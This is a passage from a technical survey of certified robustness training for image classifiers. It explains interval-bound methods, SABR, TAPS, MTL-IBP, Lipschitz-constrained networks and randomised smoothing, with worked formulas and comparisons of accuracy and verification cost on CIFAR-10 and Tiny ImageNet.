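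$$\underline{m} = (1-\beta)\,\underline{m}_{\text{IBP}} + \beta\,\underline{m}_{\text{CROWN-IBP}}$$

At β = 0 this is plain IBP, and at β = 1 it uses only the tighter limit. A weighted average of two valid lower limits is also a valid lower limit, so the certified loss remains an upper bound on the worst-case loss. In the two-input network from the previous section, the lead is $2x_1 + 3$ and both inputs are between −1 and 1. IBP gives a lower limit of −1 for the lead, the backward pass gives the true minimum of 1, and β = 1/2 gives 0.

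In most of the paper's experiments, β falls from 1 to 0 while ε rises. The tighter limit stabilises the early phase of training, when interval bounds are loosest, but the network finishes training on plain IBP. The exception is CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, where β stays at 1. At larger radii, CROWN-IBP therefore changes the course of training more than the final constraint. At every radius, the ranges inside the network are still computed with intervals.

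Training returns to IBP because earlier methods that used linear relaxations throughout seemed to over-regularise at large radii. In a small MNIST network trained this way, the second layer's weights grew until ε reached about 0.2 and then shrank, while the share of images that could not be certified rose. With CROWN-IBP, the weights kept growing. A network also adapts to the bounds it trains on. For an MNIST network trained with IBP at radius 0.3, IBP failed to certify 10.68% of the test images, while CROWN, usually the tighter method, failed on 65.26%.

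Gaussian loss smoothing, with which Balauca and colleagues train on DeepPoly, keeps the tight relaxation and averages the loss over noisy copies of the weights θ:

$$L_\sigma(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{n \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\,\sigma^2 I)}\; L(\theta + n)$$

At σ = 0 this is the original loss. Any positive σ removes the jumps, provided the original loss does not grow too fast, but the result depends heavily on the size of σ. In the earlier one-neuron example, ReLU(x + w) + 1 at w = 0.01, the DeepPoly bound has a slope of +1, which leads training away from the jump at w = 0. With σ = 0.001 the noise almost never reaches the jump, so the slope stays at +1. With σ = 0.1 the slope of the averaged bound is about −3.4, and training crosses the jump. With σ = 1 the slope is about +0.1, because the average covers such a wide range that the jump has little effect. Balauca and colleagues found the same pattern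 on a three-layer convolutional network, where a σ of 0.000001 changed little, 0.00005 removed a bad local minimum, and 0.0005 made the loss almost flat.

Balauca and colleagues estimate the smoothed slope in two ways. One algorithm, PGPE, compares the loss after adding noise to the weights with the loss after subtracting the same noise. It needs no gradients, so it can train on relaxations that have none, but with 256 noisy copies per step it explores only 128 directions, far fewer than a network has weights. The other, RGS, averages the gradients of noisy copies and runs up to 40 times faster. But in the one-neuron example, a gradient measured at a single point doesn't reflect the jump. Averaging such gradients at σ = 0.1 gives about +0.54, which still points away from the jump, however many copies are used. Balauca and colleagues acknowledge that RGS need not recover the smoothed gradient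 when the loss has jumps, so their theorem doesn't fully explain why RGS improves DeepPoly training as much as it does.

### A penalty that switches off

The certified loss never reaches zero, so it keeps pushing the weights to change even after training has proved an image robust. Training can still reduce the loss by raising the lower limits on the correct class's leads over the other classes. Polyhedral envelope regularisation stops pushing the weights once the guarantee is large enough.

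Liu, Salzmann and Süsstrunk (2019), in *Training Provably Robust Models by Polyhedral Envelope Regularization*, start from a linear lower bound on each lead, $U_i \cdot x' + p_i$, valid throughout the ball. The points where this bound equals zero form a flat surface, and the surfaces for all rival classes enclose a region around the image, the polyhedral envelope. No adversarial example can lie inside both the envelope and the ball. When the attacker may change every pixel by a limited amount, the distance from the image to the surface for rival i is

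$$d_i = \frac{U_i \cdot x + p_i}{\lVert U_i \rVert_1}$$

and the image is provably robust up to the smallest of these distances or ε, whichever is less. An image that misses the full radius can thus still get a guarantee for a smaller one. The training penalty adds up the shortfalls for the T nearest surfaces:

$$\gamma \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{nearest } T} \max\!\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{d_i}{D}\right)$$

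D is the target distance. In the two-input network, the bound is exact and the point (0, 0) is 1.5 from the surface, so a target of 1 gives no penalty and a target of 2 gives a penalty of 0.25γ. The strength γ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the ordinary training loss, which is all that remains at γ = 0. Raising γ improves certified accuracy at first, but raising it too far reduces certified accuracy because the network becomes over-regularised and harder to train.

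A variant called PER+at measures the distances from an attacked image and also trains on attacked images directly. The bounds can come from CROWN or a faster interval-style method. To save time, the program computes them for only some of the images in each training batch, and it adds the penalty only after the network has learned to classify.

Liu and colleagues cite the overall size of the weights as evidence of weaker regularisation: 94.63 for PER+at, compared with 18.08 for an older method that trains on linear relaxations. Size alone is weak evidence because it does not determine how tight the bounds are, and the accuracies are more convincing. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, with the same small architecture and a complete verifier, the interval-style version of PER+at raised natural accuracy from 60.7% to 73.3% and kept certified accuracy at 52%. On MNIST it beat CROWN-IBP at radii of 0.1 and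 0.2 but not at 0.3 or 0.4, where linear bounds get looser and the loss becomes harder to minimise.

### A small box around an attacked point

SABR, the method of Müller and colleagues, leaves the interval arithmetic as it is and gives it a smaller box. An attack first searches the perturbation ball for the image with the highest loss, $x_{\text{adv}}$. The method then places a box of radius λε so that it contains this image and stays inside the ball. To do so it limits each pixel of the box's centre $x_c$ to within (1 − λ)ε of the original. IBP passes this box through the network, and the loss is

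$$L_{\text{SABR}} = L_{\text{certified}}\big(B_{\lambda\varepsilon}(x_c)\big)$$

SABR is IBP training at λ = 1, where the box fills the ball, and adversarial training at λ = 0, where the box shrinks to the attacked image. Some later papers write the ratio λ as τ, but this τ is unrelated to propagation tightness.

In the two-input network, the lead $2x_1 + 3$ is smallest at $x_1 = -1$, where the attack ends up. The box's centre then has $x_1 = -(1-\lambda)$, and IBP gives the lower limit

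$$3 - 2(1-\lambda) - 4\lambda = 1 - 2\lambda$$

A box with a quarter of the radius gives a limit of 0.5, which is close enough to the true minimum of 1 to show a positive lead. This limit is valid for the whole ball because the attack found the worst point and the small box contains it. On a real network, the attack can miss the worst point, and then the SABR loss may be too low.

The gain is larger with ReLUs. An affine layer shrinks the output radius in proportion to the input radius, but a ReLU that is usually off can remove the uncertainty altogether. Suppose three neurons have ranges centred on −1 and a fourth has a range centred on 1. If all four radii are 2, their average radius after the ReLUs is 0.75. If the radii are halved to 1, the three negative ranges become exactly zero and the average falls by two thirds, to 0.25. Müller and colleagues prove that output radii grow faster than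 input radii whenever negative centres are more common than positive ones. In their IBP-trained CIFAR-10 network, about 74% of ReLUs were off on a typical image. The effect compounds over the layers, and in the trained networks the bounds shrank roughly exponentially as λ fell.

Their measurements at radius 2/255, with λ = 0.05, suggest how this helps. SABR's training loss pushed the weights in a direction that had a cosine similarity of 0.81 with the direction that improves natural accuracy, compared with 0.56 for IBP. (A value of 1 would mean identical directions.) SABR also left a complete verifier few ReLUs to split. Interval bounds over the whole ball could not determine whether 3.67% of the ReLUs in the SABR network were active or inactive, compared with 1.18% after IBP training and 65.5% after adversarial training.

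Implementations can further reduce how much the bounds constrain the network. Kaulen and colleagues describe ReLU shrinking, which multiplies the interval bounds by a constant below 1 before each activation.

### Attacks from inside the network

An attack can also start partway through the network. *Adversarial Training and Provable Defenses* (Balunovic and Vechev, 2020) introduced COLT, which does this one layer at a time. COLT begins with ordinary adversarial training of the whole network. It then freezes the first layer and computes a region containing all the layer's possible outputs over the ball. The attack searches that region for a point that the later layers misclassify, and training adjusts only those later layers. COLT then freezes the next layer as well and repeats the procedure until it reaches the end of the network.

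The regions are zonotopes, which describe each neuron as a sum of shared terms, so opposite terms can cancel, which boxes do not allow. COLT has no interval loss, so the weights need not suit interval bounds. But some points in a region correspond to no image, and the later layers must learn to classify those correctly too. According to Mao and colleagues, the freezing is COLT's main weakness. The early layers never train to make the regions tight, so certification needs an exact solver that takes a great deal of computation. Training a four-layer network takes almost two days, and certifying all 10,000 test images can take several days, according to COLT's code page.

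TAPS, the method of Mao and colleagues, splits the network in two and trains both parts together. IBP propagates the full perturbation ball through the early layers, which gives a box containing all possible activations at the split. For each incorrect class, a separate attack searches this box for the point where that class scores highest relative to the correct one. The resulting score differences replace the interval bounds in the certified loss. IBP overestimates the worst-case loss and the attacks underestimate it, so the two errors partly cancel. If the attacked part contains no ReLU layers, TAPS gives the same result as IBP, because interval bounds on a single affine layer are exact. If the attacked part covers the whole network, TAPS becomes a form of adversarial training. TAPS loosens the constraints only on the layers after the split, since the early layers must still produce small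 boxes.

Joint training needs a rule for how the attacked point moves when the box changes. For one neuron with limits l and u and attacked value z, Mao and colleagues set the effect of the lower limit to

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial l} = \max\!\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{z - l}{c\,(u - l)}\right)$$

and treat the upper limit in the same way. At c = 0 a limit has an effect only if the point lies exactly on it, which leaves most limits without a training signal. At c = 1 even the far limit has some effect. They use c = 0.5. For a range from 0 to 1 and a point at 0.2, the lower limit then has an effect of 0.6 and the upper limit none.

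The TAPS loss does not work well alone, so the method multiplies it by the ordinary interval loss. A product is small if either factor is small, so each training image needs a low value on only one of the two losses. A weight w sets how strongly the TAPS loss influences training relative to the interval loss. The results on MNIST at radius 0.3 were as follows:

| Training loss | Natural (%) | Under attack (%) | Certified (%) | Seconds per image to certify |
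|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval loss alone | 97.6 | 93.37 | 93.15 | 2.3 |
| Product, w = 5 | 97.94 | 94.01 | 93.62 | 6.9 |
| Product, w = 20 | 98.75 | 94.33 | 82.67 | 73.7 |
| TAPS loss alone | 98.5 | 94.50 | 17.50 | 817.1 |

The last two rows cover only the images the verifier reached within two days, but the pattern is still clear. Without the interval factor, the network withstands attacks slightly better than any other in the table, yet the verifier can prove little about it. So some of the interval constraint serves to make the network provable, beyond making it robust.

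SABR loosens the constraint on every layer by shrinking the box, but because box errors grow with depth, it tends to constrain early layers too little and late layers too much. TAPS loosens the constraint only on the late layers. STAPS combines the two methods by passing SABR's small box through the early layers and then running an adversarial attack on the remaining layers.

### Mixing the attack loss and the interval loss

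De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023) asked whether such machinery is needed. *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* calls a family of losses expressive if a single parameter α raises the loss continuously from the adversarial loss at α = 0 to the certified loss at α = 1. SABR meets this definition, with λ as the parameter. The paper also introduces three simpler families, each built from one attack and one interval pass. Below, $L_{\text{adv}}$ and $m_{\text{adv}}$ are the loss and the leads at the attacked image, and $L_{\text{IBP}}$ and $\underline{m}$ are the interval loss and the lower limits on the leads.

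$$L_{\text{CC}} = L\big((1-\alpha)\,m_{\text{adv}} + \alpha\,\underline{m}\big)$$

$$L_{\text{MTL}} = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{adv}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{IBP}}$$

$$L_{\text{Exp}} = L_{\text{adv}}^{\,1-\alpha}\; L_{\text{IBP}}^{\,\alpha}$$

CC-IBP, MTL-IBP and Exp-IBP each take a weighted average of an adversarial value and an IBP value, with weight α on the IBP value. CC-IBP averages the correct class's leads over the other classes before computing the loss, MTL-IBP averages the losses, and Exp-IBP averages their logarithms. All three are adversarial training at α = 0 and IBP training at α = 1. Changing α changes how much the interval bounds count in the loss, but not how they are computed.

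Suppose that for some image the attack loss is 0.5, the interval loss is 2.3 and α is 0.1. MTL-IBP gives 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 2.3 = 0.68. Exp-IBP gives 0.5 to the power 0.9 times 2.3 to the power 0.1, or about 0.58. CC-IBP averages the leads instead of the losses. With only two classes, these losses correspond to a lead of 0.43 at the attacked image and a lower limit of −2.19. Their weighted average is 0.17, which gives a loss of about 0.61. All three results are below log 2, or about 0.69. A certified loss below that level would prove robustness, but these results don't, because none of them is an upper bound on the worst-case loss. The interval loss is such a bound, and at 2.3 it is too high to settle whether the network is robust on this image.

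The MTL-IBP loss is never lower than either of the other two, and the same α weights the interval loss differently in each method. In the example, a small change in the interval loss changes the MTL-IBP loss one ninth as much as an equal change in the attack loss. In Exp-IBP, the effect of each loss is also divided by the size of that loss, which lowers the ratio to about one forty-first. This fits De Palma and colleagues' tuning results. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the best compromises between natural and certified accuracy came with α between 0.001 and 0.01 for MTL-IBP, around 0.01 for CC-IBP and close to 0.1 for Exp-IBP. At 8/255, all three did best with α near 0.5. Larger perturbation radii need a larger interval share, partly because branch and bound is less effective there.

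Earlier methods had combined interval losses with other losses, often on a fixed schedule. De Palma and colleagues keep α constant during training and tune it for each dataset and radius. The attack can take little compute, and they used a single step in most experiments.

### Whether a closer estimate trains a better network

Mao and colleagues attribute the success of unsound methods to their precision. They compared each method's loss estimate with the exact worst-case loss on a small MNIST network, where a solver can compute it. SABR's average error was about a sixth of IBP's, and TAPS's was a fifth of SABR's. Certified accuracy rose in the same order, from IBP to SABR to TAPS. But the methods also differ in other ways, so this ranking can't show that precision is the cause.

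De Palma and colleagues tested whether the best networks come from training losses that closely match the worst-case loss. They varied only the mixing parameter within CC-IBP, MTL-IBP and SABR, and held back a fifth of the CIFAR-10 training images for evaluation. On 100 of those images, they estimated the worst-case loss by running branch and bound for 15 seconds per rival class. The networks with the best combination of natural and worst-case loss were often not the ones whose training loss came closest to this estimate. On average, the best networks' training losses were above the estimate at a perturbation radius of 2/255 and below it at 8/255. The 8/255 result is less certain because branch and bound overestimates the worst-case loss when it runs out of time. The 2/255 result is firm, since a loss above an overestimate is even further above the true value.

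De Palma and colleagues argue that expressiveness matters more. Their evidence is that SABR and the three simple mixtures performed about equally well after careful tuning. Expressiveness explains why tuning rarely does worse than adversarial or IBP training, since the family includes both, but not why an intermediate setting should do better than either. Explaining that still requires an account of how much interval constraint a given verifier needs.

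### What the newer methods leave in place

These changes leave the rest of the IBP training procedure in place. De Palma and colleagues kept the seven-layer architecture, the gradual increase in ε, and the starting weights and stabilising penalty that Shi and colleagues designed for IBP in 2021. COLT and similar methods that add proofs to adversarial training mostly benefited from an ℓ1 penalty as well. Kaulen and colleagues reported in 2026 that all the leading methods still use the stabilising penalty.

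These components may matter as much as the loss. In 2021, Fan and Li tried an equal mixture of attack loss and interval loss as a baseline, using a layer-by-layer procedure like COLT's. IBP certified the resulting network on 26.22% of CIFAR-10 test images at 8/255. MTL-IBP with α = 0.5 has the same loss formula and reached 34.61%. De Palma and colleagues attribute the difference to the layer-by-layer training and to the starting weights and penalty, though they did not test these two explanations separately.

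Work from 2025 and 2026 has mostly extended this approach. *Support is All You Need for Certified VAE Training* (2025) applies SABR to variational autoencoders, networks that compress images and reconstruct them. In preliminary tests on CIFAR-10, using a box with one tenth of the full radius improved both ordinary and certified performance, with a much larger gain in ordinary performance. Xie and Alanwar mention one exception, a 2025 method by Koller and colleagues that propagates tighter sets than boxes during training. In 2026 Melis and colleagues proposed a training method based on adversarial distillation.

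## What a guarantee costs in accuracy and computing

Every method in the previous section has settings that trade natural accuracy for certified accuracy, so a single published result shows only one of a method's possible trade-offs. Kaulen and colleagues argue that comparing single results has misled researchers about which methods are best. In 2026 they compared four methods over a wide range of trade-offs.

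### The 2026 comparison

The four methods are IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP. Kaulen and colleagues tested them on CIFAR-10 at radii of 2/255 and 8/255, and on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes of 64-by-64-pixel images, at a radius of 1/255. All networks in the main comparison use CNN7, the field's standard seven-layer design.

For each method on each benchmark, an automatic search trained 300 networks in three runs of 100, using the results so far to choose the next settings. It varied many settings together, including the learning rate, the schedule for raising ε, the ℓ1 penalty and the weight of the interval loss. A network is on the resulting Pareto front if no other network has higher natural or certified accuracy without being lower on the other. A network with 82% natural and 64% certified accuracy and one with 80% and 65% can both be on the front, but one with 79% and 63% cannot.

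Running a complete verifier on every network would have taken too much computing, so the search estimated certified accuracy with fast incomplete verifiers. The complete verifier α,β-CROWN then checked networks from the front, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. At 8/255, the fast and complete verifiers rank the networks on each front similarly, with rank correlations from 0.84 to 1. For MTL-IBP at 2/255, the correlation is only 0.33, so the search may have missed networks with high certified accuracy under the complete verifier.

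The table shows the two networks per method that Kaulen and colleagues picked from the fronts to compare with earlier papers. Each entry gives natural accuracy, then certified accuracy, in per cent. The ordinary network has the same design and comes from CTBENCH, the benchmark by Mao and colleagues.

| Training | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.27 / not given | 91.27 / not given | 47.96 / not given |
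| IBP, higher natural | 71.40 / 55.54 | 52.59 / 35.09 | 34.24 / 20.79 |
| IBP, higher certified | 69.18 / 55.99 | 50.98 / 35.35 | 32.12 / 21.60 |
| CROWN-IBP, higher natural | 76.78 / 59.86 | 55.11 / 33.77 | 32.38 / 20.71 |
| CROWN-IBP, higher certified | 76.33 / 60.94 | 52.47 / 34.41 | 30.82 / 22.20 |
| SABR, higher natural | 81.96 / 64.11 | 56.06 / 34.26 | 42.10 / 27.42 |
| SABR, higher certified | 80.15 / 64.44 | 54.93 / 34.96 | 40.61 / 28.86 |
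| MTL-IBP, higher natural | 79.95 / 63.99 | 55.29 / 34.49 | 39.80 / 30.45 |
| MTL-IBP, higher certified | 79.87 / 64.54 | 54.18 / 35.27 | 39.75 / 30.67 |

At the two small radii, only SABR and MTL-IBP networks remain on the front when all the methods are pooled. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that SABR is better when natural accuracy matters most, and that MTL-IBP is better when certified accuracy matters most. At 2/255, SABR has a clear advantage of two points in natural accuracy at the same certified accuracy. MTL-IBP has a clear advantage only on Tiny ImageNet, where its certified accuracy is 1.8 points higher. Its lead at 2/255 is only 0.1 points, which is small given that retraining with different random seeds gave standard deviations of up to half a point.

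At 8/255, all four methods contribute to the pooled front. The certified accuracies in the table differ by at most 1.6 points, so no method is clearly ahead on that measure. Kaulen and colleagues report that IBP and CROWN-IBP do best at the end of the front with high natural accuracy, and the two newer methods at the end with high certified accuracy. The networks in the table show the opposite pattern, with SABR highest in natural accuracy and IBP highest in certified accuracy.

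Progress since 2021 has been just as uneven. Shi and colleagues' version of IBP, from that year, certified 52.85% of images at 2/255 and 34.97% at 8/255. The best figures in the table are almost 12 points higher at 2/255 but only 0.4 points higher at 8/255. Natural accuracy at 8/255 rose from 48.94% for Shi and colleagues' network to 54.18% for the MTL-IBP network with the higher certified accuracy.

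### Why the CTBENCH results differ

In 2024, Mao and colleagues showed that many published comparisons were unfair. They put the main methods into one program, corrected errors in how earlier code rescaled each layer's activity, and tuned every method systematically. Almost all methods improved, and the newer ones' advantage shrank at large radii. On MNIST at radius 0.3, the best newer method left 8.15% fewer images uncertified than IBP in the published results, but only 2.48% fewer after equal tuning. On CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, IBP certified 35.28% of images and MTL-IBP 35.41%.

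The two studies' results agree more closely at large radii than at small ones. On Tiny ImageNet, CTBENCH reports 35.97% natural and 27.73% certified accuracy for MTL-IBP, far above SABR's 30.58% and 20.96%. Kaulen and colleagues found SABR networks that beat CTBENCH's MTL-IBP result on both measures, including one with 40.61% natural and 28.86% certified accuracy. For CROWN-IBP at 2/255, they raised natural accuracy from CTBENCH's 67.60% to 76.33% and certified accuracy from 57.11% to 60.94%.

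Much of the difference comes from how the studies searched for training settings. Mao and colleagues tried settings from a fixed grid and reported one network per method, chosen for its certified accuracy. They also left out the gradual shift from the natural loss to the certified loss, which Kaulen and colleagues found crucial for the older methods. The studies used different verifiers too, but a verifier can't affect natural accuracy, where some of the largest differences lie. Software is also an unlikely cause, because Kaulen and colleagues retrained networks in their own program with settings from the original papers and mostly got similar accuracies.

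Both studies chose settings by their results on the test images, which is common in this field but favours networks that happen to do well on those images. Kaulen and colleagues repeated their CIFAR-10 searches with a fifth of the training images held back for choosing settings, and measured the chosen networks on the test set. Every front was worse at 2/255, and almost every front was worse at 8/255. Some of the drop could come from having fewer images to train on, but the figures in the table, like those in earlier papers, are probably higher than the networks would achieve on new images. The bias could also slightly favour SABR and MTL-IBP, since they have more settings to tune.

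### The newest networks

Two methods from 2026 train a certified network to imitate an adversarially trained "teacher" of the same design. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) trains the network to copy the teacher's activations just before its last layer. Averaged over six training runs at 2/255, this raised natural accuracy from 79.83% to 81.59% and certified accuracy from 63.51% to 64.43%. At 8/255, natural accuracy rose by one percentage point and certified accuracy did not change measurably. On a version of ImageNet with 1,000 classes and 64-pixel images, the method reached 28.62% natural and 14.12% certified accuracy at 1/255.

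Melis and colleagues train their networks to copy the teacher's class probabilities instead. They report certified accuracies of 65.08% at 2/255, 35.84% at 8/255 and 28.19% on Tiny ImageNet. They call these the best results for ReLU networks, but they compare them with CTBENCH figures, and the MTL-IBP networks of Kaulen and colleagues have higher certified accuracy on Tiny ImageNet. A CNN7 network trained with MTL-IBP and prepared for the verification competition VNN-COMP 2026 also does better at 2/255. Ladner and colleagues list its natural accuracy as 83.54% and its certified accuracy as 66.04%.

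### What the verifier costs

Proving robustness can take far more computing than finding good training settings. For MTL-IBP at 2/255, the search for settings took 237 hours, while complete verification of ten networks from the front took 1,315 hours, an average of 47 seconds per image. Verifying IBP networks took only 7 seconds per image. At 8/255, the averages ranged from 9 to 16 seconds. Guaranteeing robustness for a new image requires running verification again.

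Konstantin Kaulen, who trained the competition network at 2/255, prepared five others for the same benchmark, also with MTL-IBP. Before choosing the competition tasks, he ran α,β-CROWN on all 10,000 test images for each of the six networks, again with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Of these 60,000 tasks, 2,994 timed out, and these alone took more than 800 hours of computing. The timeout rate was 6.58% for the standard network at 2/255 and 14.33% for a wider one, but about 1.3% for both networks at 8/255.

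At 2/255, timeouts make it hard to compare networks. The standard network's true robust accuracy is between 66.04% and 72.62%, and the wider network's is between 60.28% and 74.61%, so either could be more robust. At 8/255, timeouts explain little of the plateau, because even a perfect verifier could raise the standard network's certified accuracy from 35.49% to at most 36.83%.

Kaulen and colleagues want researchers to design training methods that make networks quick to verify, instead of giving verifiers more time. They worry that the computing now needed restricts the field to groups with large clusters. On CIFAR-10, a limit of 100 seconds per image gave nearly the same fronts as 1,000 seconds, and it cut the verification time for SABR at 2/255 from 1,585 hours to 227. Reducing the number of training trials worsened the fronts more than shortening the time limit did.

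A shorter time limit is sensible for comparing methods, but relying only on fast, incomplete verification would remove much of the recent progress at 2/255. Kaulen and colleagues retrained networks with published settings and checked them with CROWN, a fast incomplete verifier. It certified 53.21% of images for IBP, 50.09% for MTL-IBP and 46.29% for SABR. The original papers, using complete verifiers, had reported 63.24% for MTL-IBP and 62.84% for SABR. The less constrained methods therefore outperform IBP only with slower verification, so a guarantee now sacrifices less accuracy but takes more computing.

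### How much of the loss is avoidable

At small radii, certified training no longer needs aggressive regularisation. At 2/255, the natural accuracy of IBP in CTBENCH was 24 points below the ordinary network's, and the competition network has cut that gap to 8 points. On Tiny ImageNet, De Palma's method has cut the gap from 21 points to 4. Mao and colleagues also found that, at small radii, the networks with the highest certified accuracy had the lowest propagation tightness, which was close to zero for the best networks.

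At a radius of 8/255, the regularisation is still strong. The competition network's natural accuracy is 57.19%, 34 points below the ordinary network's. Tightness remains high, and Mao and colleagues found no clear relation between tightness and certified accuracy at this radius. On CIFAR-10 at the same radius, all the certified methods they tested left fewer neurons active than adversarial training did.

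Adversarial training gives a rough way to separate the cost of robustness from the cost of provability. At 8/255, the better of the two adversarially trained networks in CTBENCH has 78.95% natural accuracy and keeps 42.48% under attack. That is 12 points of natural accuracy below the ordinary network, and the competition network loses another 22. The comparison is not decisive, because the adversarially trained network's true robustness is unknown. De Palma tried to certify a similar network on 500 images at this radius and succeeded on none. (On Tiny ImageNet he certified 17.4% of images for an adversarially trained network, so such networks are not always impossible to verify.)

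An experiment by Melis and colleagues gives more direct evidence. At a perturbation radius of 2/255, a network trained only to imitate its teacher had 88.64% natural accuracy and 73.62% accuracy under attack. Adding the interval loss, with the same network design and the same teacher accuracies, lowered these to 79.21% and 68.39%. If natural accuracy had fallen only because the network became more robust, accuracy under attack should have risen. The drop in both suggests that much of the loss at this radius comes from making the network's robustness provable with interval bounds.

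The task itself may still cause some of the loss, and theoretical work suggests that accuracy and robustness can conflict for any method. Mao and colleagues found that certified networks fail on many of the same images. On MNIST at radius 0.3, all six methods failed to certify the same 452 of the 10,000 test images, whereas independent failures would have left almost no such images. These digits may be hard to classify robustly with any method, but all six methods use interval bounds on the same network design, so they could also share a weakness.

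SortNet, a network designed so that no output can change by more than the largest change to an input, reaches 40.39% certified accuracy at 8/255. This is about 4.5 points above the best ReLU network, so the task alone does not explain the plateau at this radius. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks have a fundamental limitation there. However, SortNet's natural accuracy is only 54.84%, so it improves guaranteed robustness without recovering the lost accuracy. At 2/255 its certified accuracy is 56.94%, well below that of the best ReLU networks.

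## Guarantees from limited sensitivity and from added noise

Interval bounds cause much of the accuracy loss in certified training, but guarantees can be obtained without them. One alternative limits how much any change in the input can alter the network's output. Another classifies many noisy copies of the input and takes a vote. Research on both mostly measures a change by its ℓ2 length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. The perturbations allowed under this norm form a round ball, whereas those under the ℓ∞ norm of the earlier sections form a box.

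### From a Lipschitz constant to a radius

A network's Lipschitz constant L is the largest factor by which it can magnify a change. If the input moves by a distance d, the list of scores moves by at most Ld. The lead of the top class over a rival shrinks fastest when one score falls and the other rises by the same amount. If the list of scores moves by a distance s, each of the two can change by s/√2, so the lead shrinks by at most √2 s. It therefore stays positive as long as √2 Ld is smaller than the lead, which gives a certified radius of

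$$R = \frac{f(x)_y - \max_{j \ne y} f(x)_j}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

where y is the top class. With a lead of 0.9 and a constant of 1, the radius is 0.9/1.414, or about 0.64.

The formula needs only the scores from a single run of the network, which *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) presents as the main attraction of this approach. The formula works on any new image, but without a label it shows only that the network's answer is stable, not that it is correct.

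A large lead gives only a small certified radius if the constant is also large. Brau and colleagues plot the surroundings of a CIFAR-10 image on which an ordinary network has a lead of 10.2. The lead drops to zero at a distance of about 0.07 from the image, so the network's constant must be at least 100. A network with a constant of 1 has a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same image.

### Keeping the constant at 1

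A network's Lipschitz constant is at most the product of its layers' constants, so if every layer has a constant of at most 1, the network does too. The constant of an affine layer is the largest factor by which its weight matrix can stretch a vector, and the constant of ReLU is 1.

In an ordinary network, the product of the layers' constants can be far higher than the true constant of the whole network. Suppose one layer doubles the first of two numbers and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they leave both numbers unchanged, so the true constant is 1, but the product is 2 × 2 = 4.

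Orthogonal matrices avoid this problem because they rotate or reflect vectors without changing their length. Negative weights don't loosen the bound either. In the earlier two-input network, where the interval range was twice as wide as necessary, the first layer has the rows (1, 1) and (1, −1). This matrix is √2 times an orthogonal matrix, so its constant is √2. The second layer's constant is also √2, and the product of the two is 2, the exact constant of the function $2x_1$.

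The simplest way to get orthogonal weights is to add a penalty on $\lVert W^\top W - I \rVert^2$ to the loss, but this makes the weights only approximately orthogonal. Most methods instead compute the weights from unconstrained numbers with a formula that always keeps them within the limit. For example, the matrix exponential of $\theta - \theta^\top$ is orthogonal for any square matrix $\theta$. In two dimensions it is a rotation, and training adjusts the angle. Such formulas add computation to every training step.

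*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reduces this computation by starting from orthogonal matrices and changing them only by small rotations, which a few terms of a series approximate well. After each pass through the training data, the program replaces every matrix with the nearest exactly orthogonal one.

Hu and colleagues also drop convolutions. They prove that a convolution on a single channel with wrap-around edges preserves length only if it has exactly one non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution can only shift the image and may flip its sign. Their network therefore combines neighbouring positions by shifting some of its channels. It has up to two billion parameters.

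Transformers are harder to fit into this scheme. Their attention layers multiply the input by itself, so they have no finite Lipschitz constant unless redesigned. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

### What the limit costs

A constant of 1 does not by itself reduce accuracy. Dividing all the scores of an ordinary network by its constant gives a network with a constant of 1 and the same answers, but its certified radii are as small as before. The limits on each layer do not have to rule out good classifiers either. Some designs can approximate any single-output function with a constant of 1, although nobody has proved this for several outputs.

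Accuracy falls when training demands large leads. A common loss subtracts an offset s from each lead $m_i$ and divides by a temperature t:

$$t \,\log\Big(1 + \sum_{i \ne y} e^{-(m_i - s)/t}\Big)$$

The offset is typically √2 Lε, the lead that certifies radius ε. The temperature determines how strongly training keeps pushing to increase a lead that already exceeds the offset. With two classes and a lead 0.5 above the offset, the push is less than 1% of its maximum at t = 0.1 and 38% at t = 1. According to Brau and colleagues, higher temperatures improve certified accuracy at large radii but lower natural accuracy.

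Hu and colleagues trained the two-billion-parameter network on full-size ImageNet photographs, once for a radius of 36/255 (about 0.14) and once for a radius of 1. Natural accuracy was 57.0% with the smaller radius and 41.0% with the larger. The layers have the same limits in both cases, so the 16-point difference comes from the training settings.

Network capacity also affects accuracy. Quadrupling the network's width raised natural accuracy on 400 of the ImageNet classes from 40.5% to 51.7%, and certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. By contrast, doubling the width of an interval-trained CIFAR-10 network had hardly helped.

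The same reasoning works for boxes. In an ℓ∞ distance net, each neuron compares its inputs with its weights and outputs the largest difference, plus a bias. If no input changes by more than ε, neither does the output, so the Lipschitz constant is 1 in the ℓ∞ norm. The top score can fall by ε while a rival rises by ε, so the certified radius is half the top score's lead, or 0.45 for a lead of 0.9. These networks are hard to train because only one weight per neuron affects the output at a time. SortNet, from the previous section, generalises this neuron to a weighted sum of the sorted differences.

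### Certifying a vote

Randomised smoothing puts no limit on the network's weights. It starts from any classifier, called the base classifier, and adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. The smoothed classifier's answer is the class that the base classifier gives most often under this noise. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that this answer cannot change within an ℓ2 radius of

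$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

Here $p_A$ is the probability of the top class and $p_B$ that of the runner-up. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With σ = 0.5, $p_A$ = 0.9 and $p_B$ = 0.1, $\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ is 1.28 and $\Phi^{-1}(p_B)$ is −1.28, so the radius is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

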